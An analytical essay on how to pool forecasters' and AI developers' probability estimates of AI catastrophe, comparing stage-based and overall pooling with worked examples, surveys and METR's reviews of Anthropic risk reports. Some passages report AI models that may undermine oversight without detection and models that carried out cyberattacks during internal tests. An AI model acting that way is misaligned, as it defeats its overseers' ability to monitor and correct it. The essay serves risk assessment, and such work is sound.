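Froolow, a health economist, surveyed 42 readers of three websites where AI risk is a common topic. Respondents estimated the probability of each stage in a similar list, as well as the overall probability of catastrophe. The questions were conditional on AGI having been invented, set no deadline, and excluded catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause. Froolow averaged the answers to each question using the geometric mean of odds. The average overall estimate was 23.2%, and the product of the average stage estimates was 18.7%. For the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

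The essay's headline figure of 1.6% comes from a simulation. In each of 5,000 rounds, the program picked a respondent at random for each of the six questions and multiplied the six answers. It drew again at each stage, so one person's answer on alignment could be multiplied by another's on whether people could contain a misaligned AI.

In the discussion that followed, Froolow also calculated what happens when each respondent's answers stay together.

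| | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.7% | 1.6% |

The first column compares stage pooling with bottom-line pooling, where each person's total is the product of their stage probabilities. Mixing the answers cuts the result almost in half. But most of the fall to 1.6% comes from the choice of average. If one person's stages multiply to 50% and another's to 0.005%, the mean is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds is 0.7%.

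With this average, the result depends on the order of the steps. Averaging the answers at each stage and then multiplying gives 18.7%, while multiplying each person's answers first and then averaging the products gives 2.3%. Near-certain answers strongly affect the average for a single stage, because 99% is odds of 99 to 1. But when one person's answers for six stages are multiplied together, a single low answer can make the product low even if the other five are near certain.

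Froolow thought respondents' totals agreed with their stages because 23.2% and 18.7% are close. A fairer test would compare each person's stated total with the product of their own stage probabilities. Averaged the same way, these are 23.2% and 2.3%. Some answers are missing, and Froolow changed every answer of 0% to 1%, which affects the two figures differently. A total of 0% becomes 1%, while answers of 0% at two stages give a product of at most 0.01%. Even so, the tenfold gap suggests that many people's stage probabilities implied much less risk than the totals they stated.

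Froolow cared less about the 1.6% than about the spread of the simulated results. About half were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or more. Froolow concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The method comes from a paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why humans have seen no aliens. If a coin toss decided whether the universe has 10 billion other civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but seeing none would not be surprising.

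The comparison fails when the uncertain quantity is the probability of a single event. If a coin toss decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the risk before the toss is 18%, and that is the figure to use in a bet. A reader applied this to Froolow's simulation, which gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7% to the overall risk, which is already more than 1.6%. Froolow replied that both averages could plausibly be defended and that the spread was the main point.

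The result is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. Removing the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each stage raises the geometric figure to about 7%. Froolow acknowledged that correlated answers are a serious weakness of the method, and estimated that ignoring the correlation might have lowered the result by about half. An error of that size seemed tolerable to Froolow when forecasters disagree by factors of ten or more, but it would matter to a group with a 5% threshold.

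The stage data were more useful than the totals for finding where people disagree. The self-described experts were more worried than the whole group mainly because they gave higher answers to the fifth question, whether misaligned AI would go on to disempower humanity. They averaged 75.9% on that question, compared with 57.0% for all respondents. The totals alone would show that experts were more worried, but not that this question was the main reason.

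The newer estimates described earlier cannot be used for this kind of comparison, because none comes from a group whose members gave both stage probabilities and an overall estimate.

### Whether the numbers are reliable enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to both methods. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments must justify costly restrictions to people who reasonably disagree, and that a number without a sound method behind it is not a justification. They also suspect that estimates are too high, because people who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a common scoring rule penalizes forecasters far more for giving 0% to an event that then happens than for exaggerating a rare risk.

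In their view, a good record on other questions does not solve the problem, because it is weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better by the log score, and around a trillion by the Brier score.

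Those numbers depend heavily on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would affect both equally, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score. If the questions covered only events whose true chance is below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. The difference is therefore detectable in principle, but the practical objection still holds because nobody has 1,000 resolved questions that resemble AI catastrophe.

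Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Developers who pool estimates before a release are private decision-makers, but the risk they are judging would fall on everyone, so it is hard for them to avoid the demand for an explanation. Stage estimates provide at least part of that explanation.

The economist Ezra Karger, who worked on the persuasion tournament, defends the numbers as a reference point. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), he says that disagreements about policy in such a complicated area are much harder to discuss without probabilities. He compares the tournament with surveys that have tracked professional forecasts of the economy since the 1960s. The comparison supports collecting forecasts regularly more than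 trusting them, because economists, unlike forecasters of catastrophe, can check their inflation forecasts against the actual figure every year.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied differently, arguing that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is also a prediction. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. Unreliable estimates are a reason to prefer decisions that work across a wide range of them, but a group choosing between releasing a model and holding it back may have no such option.

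The probability of an AI catastrophe also depends on what people do to prevent it. For an asteroid, forecasters can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no comparable baseline, because making a system do what its users want is part of building a good product. Two developers who agree about everything else could give different overall estimates because one assumes more safety work. Stage estimates have the same problem unless the group specifies how much safety work to assume at each stage.

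Short-term questions partly avoid the long wait for answers. Researchers interviewed experts to find earlier events that would change forecasts of extinction by 2100, then asked eight superforecasters how much each event would change theirs. The resulting questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. However, the adversarial collaboration found that the worried group would learn most from questions about alignment research, and the sceptics from the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. A single list of stages may therefore cover one group's uncertainties better than the other's.

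### What would score the two methods

No outcome is available yet to score either method. Even if Carlsmith's systems became feasible, that would not show which method is more accurate, because both give the timelines stage the same probability, the mean of 62.2%. Both totals would rise by the same factor. If each reviewer's total is the product of their stage probabilities, bottom-line pooling would go from 10.6% to 17.0% and stage pooling from 5.6% to 9.0%.

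The methods separate at later stages, where averaging the products is equivalent to giving more weight to people who expected the earlier stages.

| | Implied by averaging products | Plain stage average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 62% | 62% |
| Incentives | 66% | 69% |
| Alignment difficulty | 59% | 51% |
| High-impact failures | 66% | 58% |
| Disempowerment | 71% | 52% |
| Catastrophe | 94% | 85% |

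The two figures differ most for disempowerment. Observers could test those two figures only after AI systems had done about a trillion dollars of damage, and if disempowerment followed, the result would come too late to help anyone choose a pooling method.

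## Which method gives optimism more influence

Pooling stage probabilities gives more influence to a developer who is optimistic at every stage, while pooling overall estimates gives more to one who is pessimistic at every stage. Neither method corrects optimism that all the developers share. The size of these effects depends on how many developers and stages there are and on who writes the list of stages.

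### One optimist

Suppose two of three developers give North's stage estimates of 80%, 50% and 30%, which multiply to 12%, and the third gives zero at every stage. Bottom-line pooling averages 12%, 12% and 0% to get 8%, which is two-thirds of the others' total. Stage pooling reduces the average at each of the three stages to two-thirds of the others' estimate, so the total falls to two-thirds cubed, or about 30%, of their 12%, which is 3.6%. The 5% rule would therefore block the step under bottom-line pooling and allow it under stage pooling.

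If one of n developers assigns zero probability to every stage and the rest agree, bottom-line pooling multiplies the others' overall estimate by (1 − 1/n), while stage pooling with k stages multiplies it by (1 − 1/n)ᵏ. For three developers, the table shows the pooled result as a share of the overall estimate that two of them agree on, with the third optimistic to different degrees.

| Third developer's estimate at each stage | Bottom-line, 3 stages | Stage, 3 stages | Bottom-line, 6 stages | Stage, 6 stages |
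| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fifth lower than the others' | 84% | 81% | 75% | 66% |
| Half the others' | 71% | 58% | 67% | 33% |
| Zero | 67% | 30% | 67% | 9% |

A mild optimist has about the same effect under both methods when there are three stages. An extreme optimist has much more effect under stage pooling, because the bottom-line pooled estimate can't fall below 67% whatever the third developer says.

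For stage pooling to give an optimist more influence, the optimist also has to be optimistic about the later stages. If the third developer gives zero for dangerous capability but agrees with the others about the later stages, both methods give 8%. But this developer has little reason to answer the later questions carefully, since it thinks those stages will never be reached. If it puts zero for them, stage pooling gives 3.6%, and if it puts 100%, stage pooling gives 19%. Bottom-line pooling gives 8% in every case because the developer's total is always zero.

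North and South show how the methods divide influence between people with less extreme views. Suppose one of them lowers its estimated probability of safeguard failure by 10 percentage points.

| | Fall in bottom-line result | Fall in stage-pooled result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North lowers its estimate from 30% to 20% | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| South lowers its estimate from 10% to 0% | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |

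Under bottom-line pooling, North's opinion of safeguards counts ten times as much as South's, because North thinks the safeguards are ten times as likely to face a misaligned, capable system. Stage pooling gives the two opinions equal influence, so it shifts influence from North to South, the developer that considers such a system less likely.

### One pessimist

Pooling overall estimates gives a lone pessimist a lot of power. With five developers and a 5% limit on the average, any developer whose estimate is above 25% can block a step alone, even if the other four estimate zero. Pooling stage probabilities prevents this if the other four give zero at each of three stages. Even if the fifth gives 100% at every stage, each average is 20% and the product is 0.8%, which is below the limit.

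Stage pooling can also overrule a majority. Suppose three of the five developers are certain of catastrophe and the other two are certain that none of the stages will happen. Bottom-line pooling gives a 60% chance of catastrophe. Stage pooling gives 60% for each of six stages, which multiply to 4.7%, so the group goes ahead.

The difference in power between optimists and pessimists partly reflects how far each can move from the other estimates. If everyone else is at 12%, an optimist can go at most 12 points lower, while a pessimist can go up to 88 points higher. Bottom-line pooling counts each point equally, so a pessimist can shift the result further than an optimist with the same weight.

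The choice of method matters if developers answer strategically. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, warns that experts can be biased and may try to steer a decision towards their own preferences. Suppose four developers each put the risk at 12% and a fifth wants permission to release a model. If overall estimates are pooled, the fifth can lower the result only to 9.6% by reporting zero. If stage probabilities are pooled, reporting zero for every stage lowers the result to 6.1% with three stages and 3.1% with six. With six stages, the fifth developer could also lower the result to 4.5% by putting each stage at a quarter of the others' figure.

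A developer that wants to hold back a rival has the opposite opportunity. If the other four share South's estimates and its total of 0.4%, the developer can block the step under bottom-line pooling by reporting any total above 23.4%. Under stage pooling, even reporting 100% at all three stages gives a pooled estimate of only 4.1%, which is too low to block the step. A group that fears false alarms therefore has a reason to prefer stage pooling. However, a company can usually carry out a delayed release later but can't recall model weights once it has published them.

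### What medians change

Using medians removes most of a lone extremist's influence. If two of three developers give North's estimates, both methods give 12% whether the third says zero or 100% at every stage. But whenever two developers agree, the third's estimates have no effect, even if the third is the only one to have noticed a real danger.

As with Carlsmith's reviewers, stage medians can miss optimism when each developer is optimistic about a different stage. Suppose three developers each give 10% for one of three stages and 90% for the other two, and the 10% falls on a different stage for each developer. Every developer's total is 8.1%, so the median total is also 8.1%. But only one developer gives 10% at any stage, so the median at every stage is 90%, and multiplying those medians gives 72.9%.

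Stage medians discard pessimism in the same way. Suppose three developers each give 10% for two of three stages and 90% for the other, and each picks a different stage for the 90%. Every developer's overall estimate is 0.9%, but the stage medians multiply to 0.1%. Switching to medians therefore limits the influence of one person who gives extreme estimates for every stage, but it also ignores concerns that only one person has about each stage.

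### Optimism that everyone shares

If every developer lowers each of its three stage estimates by a fifth, the product of those estimates falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of what it was. The pooled estimate falls by the same proportion under both methods if the developers get their totals by multiplying. For North and South, it falls from 6.2% to 3.2% under bottom-line pooling and from 3.6% to 1.8% under stage pooling. The 5% rule would have blocked the step under bottom-line pooling before the change, but now allows it under both methods.

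If the developers lower each of six stage estimates by 20%, the product falls to 26% of what it would have been. Adding stages also makes the bias harder to spot, because each error can be smaller. To halve a product of three stages, the developers must lower each estimate by about 21%, but with six stages 11% is enough. An outside reviewer might well challenge an estimate of 50% that ought to be 63%, but would have a harder time objecting to 50% when it ought to be 56%.

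Pooling overall estimates avoids this compounding of optimism only when developers judge the total directly. If they understate the total by a fifth, the group's figure falls to 80% of what it would otherwise be. But they might understate it by more, since a company that wants to release a model may find it easier to adopt one convenient total than to defend three convenient stage estimates.

A single optimistic assumption can also lower the estimates for several stages. The first claim in Anthropic's August argument about misalignment is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. Later claims rely on this one, since the absence of observed misalignment is reassuring only if Anthropic would have observed it. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that the models may be better at undermining oversight undetected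 than it believes. If they are, the estimates for misalignment and for failed safeguards are both too low.

### Who chooses the stages

People are reluctant to give probabilities near 100%, so adding a stage can lower the product even when the earlier stages guarantee that it will happen. If the group averages 90% for each of four such stages, a risk of 12% becomes 7.9%.

Adding a stage can also change which event is being estimated. Suppose someone adds "the damage is permanent" to the end of North's list, and everyone gives it 40%. The estimate falls from 12% to 4.8%, which is below the 5% limit. That could be a sound estimate of permanent catastrophe, but the group may have chosen the limit for a broader event.

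Merging stages changes the stage-pooled result just as splitting them does, even though North's and South's totals stay the same:

| List of stages | Stage-pooled result |
| --- | --- |
| Capability; misalignment; failed safeguards | 3.6% |
| Capability and misalignment; failed safeguards | 4.4% |
| Capability; misalignment and failed safeguards | 4.8% |
| The whole catastrophe | 6.2% |

A group member can lower the pooled figure by splitting the stages on which the same people are consistently optimistic, or raise it by merging those stages, without misstating any probability. Other members may not think to contest the choice because it can look like a technical detail.

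Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, discuss the same problem for estimates of any quantity. Analysts had mostly relied on judgment to decide how many parts to split an estimate into. Mosleh and Bier argue that both the number of parts and the way analysts recombine them can change the answer significantly, and they give examples in which a poor choice leads to large errors.

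Stage pooling favours optimists only when the chain ends in catastrophe. Suppose survival requires people to avoid two dangers in turn, misuse of AI and then loss of control. One developer gives each danger a 60% chance and another gives each a 10% chance, where the estimates for loss of control assume that people have avoided misuse. Their estimates imply survival chances of 16% and 81%, so bottom-line pooling gives a 51.5% risk of catastrophe. Stage pooling averages the chances of avoiding each danger, giving 65% for each, so the chance of survival is about 42% and the risk is about 58%. The consistently pessimistic developer therefore has more influence under stage pooling.

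### Checking stages against evidence

The best argument for pooling stage probabilities is that people can test some stages before a catastrophe happens. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. A project summary in the grant database Grantome compares two analyses that engineers could have made beforehand. If they had counted only accidents, they would have found none in 23 flights, and the shuttle would have looked more reliable after each one. But O-rings had eroded on six of those flights, and engineers who included this in their analysis would have found a substantial remaining risk.

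A simple way to estimate a rate from a few trials is to add one to the number of accidents and two to the number of flights before dividing. This gives an accident risk of 8.3% after ten safe flights and 4% after 23. Applying the same rule to the stages gives a 28% chance of erosion (7 out of 25) and a 12.5% chance of an accident given erosion (1 out of 8). Their product is 3.5%, slightly lower than the 4% estimated directly.

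Dividing the problem into stages does not by itself produce an alarming estimate. If engineers had put the chance of an accident given erosion at 25%, the estimate would have been 7%. The erosion matters because engineers can examine a damaged seal and judge how close it came to failing, while an analyst who looked only at whether the shuttle came back would have had no such evidence.

Engineers use the term "aggregation error" for the error that comes from ignoring information about a system's parts. According to the Grantome summary, it disappears only under conditions that are unlikely to hold in practice, and *Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems* describes it as almost inevitable. Studying the whole system is fairly cheap but can give misleading results, while studying every component is more accurate but can be too expensive. The paper derives limits on the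 size of the error for several kinds of system that are never more than twice the actual error. An analyst can use these limits to decide whether the extra detail is worth the expense.

These limits rely on models of how components fail and on data about those components, and AI developers have neither for catastrophe. The Grantome summary also distinguishes aggregation error from modelling error and from errors in a model's inputs. According to the summary, a detailed analysis reduces some errors and a simple one reduces others. An estimate built from many badly judged stages could be less accurate than a single overall estimate.

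Near misses are still informative. Paté-Cornell describes how BP ignored several of them before its 2010 accident in the Gulf of Mexico, where the crew hoped that a well that had not yet failed catastrophically would not fail on their watch. AI companies have had incidents too. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating in August because of incidents that included one it disclosed in June, in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. No catastrophe followed, so a count of catastrophes would not have changed, but the incidents are evidence about what the models can do, what they will attempt and whether the barriers around them hold.

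Evidence about one stage can also lead both pooling methods to the same decision. Suppose a joint test of safeguards persuades North and South to agree on the probability that safeguards fail. If both adopt North's 30%, bottom-line pooling gives 6.6% and stage pooling gives 5.4%, so the step is blocked under either method. If both adopt South's 10%, the results are 2.2% and 1.8%, and the step is allowed under either method, even though the developers still disagree about capability and misalignment.

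Paté-Cornell recommends limiting experts to the parts of an analysis where they have experience. A company that has run monitoring for years might know most about safeguards, while another might know most about how soon new capabilities will arrive. Stage pooling can give each company more weight on the stages it knows best. Under bottom-line pooling, the companies can share their evidence and revise their own chains, as North and South did after the test.

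### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

METR's review of Anthropic's August argument shows how much an overall estimate can leave out. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the company's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

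The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions, and METR says it did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

The reason for a low estimate determines how long it will stay low. Take an imaginary company and an imaginary reviewer who agree on the total:

| | Company | Reviewer |
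| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capability | 50% | 2% |
| Misalignment, given capability | 10% | 50% |
| Failed safeguards, given both | 10% | 50% |
| Whole catastrophe | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Whole catastrophe, once the capability exists | 1% | 25% |

Before the capability exists, bottom-line pooling gives 0.5% and nobody appears to disagree. Stage pooling gives 2.3%, which at least differs from the shared total, though a reader would not know why. Once the capability exists, the two totals are 1% and 25%. The earlier agreement was a case of spurious unanimity, and the group could have foreseen the split by comparing the two columns.

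METR found a similar pattern in the company's argument about automated research and development. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claim in Anthropic's February report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field. METR agreed with the claim but said the evidence in the report did not establish it. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of evidence that came out after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

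Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. Reviewers can find mistakes like these only when a company sets out its reasoning, and METR would have had much less to check if Anthropic had published only a total of 0.5%.

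In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November with the August report that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two assessors can therefore agree that the overall risk is low while disagreeing about whether the first warning sign has appeared.

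### Collecting both kinds of estimate

Several safeguards would make it harder to manipulate a process that collects both stage estimates and totals.

The group should fix the list of stages before anyone gives a number. A chair who has seen North's and South's estimates could pick any of the four results from 3.6% to 6.2% by choosing which stages to merge. But a list written too early may miss what people disagree about, so the developers should first exchange written reasons, then agree on the stages, and then submit their numbers simultaneously.

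The list also needs a line for catastrophes that happen some other way. Suppose South gives 0.4% for the three stages and another 3% for deliberate misuse, while North adds nothing. The estimate from bottom-line pooling then rises from 6.2% to 7.7%. The estimate from stage pooling, with the average extra risk added, rises from 3.6% to 5.1%, which is enough to block the step. Leaving out this line would favour optimism under stage pooling, and also under bottom-line pooling if the developers calculated their totals from the list.

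Each developer should also give a total and reconcile it with its stage estimates. A developer can easily end up replacing its total with the product of its stage estimates, so the group should record the first total and ask the developer to write down which numbers it changed and why. If several developers lower their totals without being able to say why, they may simply have trusted the multiplication.

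The group can then average the overall probabilities from each whole chain, after adding any risk from outside the list to each. This removes the extra influence that stage pooling gives to a consistent optimist, and splitting or merging stages no longer changes the result if the developers' own totals stay the same. It does not reduce the lone pessimist's influence. The group can still publish weighted stage figures that multiply to the final result, which for North and South are 60%, 37% and 28%.

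Publishing the plain stage-pooled result next to the pooled overall estimate would show how much the choice of method matters. The gap between them is a poor measure of disagreement, though, because disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out and leave no gap. Publishing every developer's row of estimates would be much more informative, and would also reveal any developer whose estimates were all zero.

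Companies may not want to publish those rows, but they could give them to an outside assessor. The exercise that METR ran at four rival companies in February and March is a partial precedent. It shows that rivals will cooperate with one assessor, but not that they would hand over their own probabilities, because METR assessed the risk itself.

The assessor could also bring the experts together. Paté-Cornell notes that analysts can weight experts' opinions by credibility, but that in some cases it works better to have the experts discuss their sources and mental models. Discussion is especially useful against shared optimism, because adding one more forecaster to the average does little. Suppose five developers all lower their probability for each of three stages by a fifth, and the group adds an outside reviewer who doesn't. The pooled estimate rises from 51% of what it would be without the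 reductions to 59% under bottom-line pooling and 58% under stage pooling. If the reviewer instead persuades every developer to halve its reductions, the estimate rises to 73% under both methods, even without counting the reviewer's own estimate.
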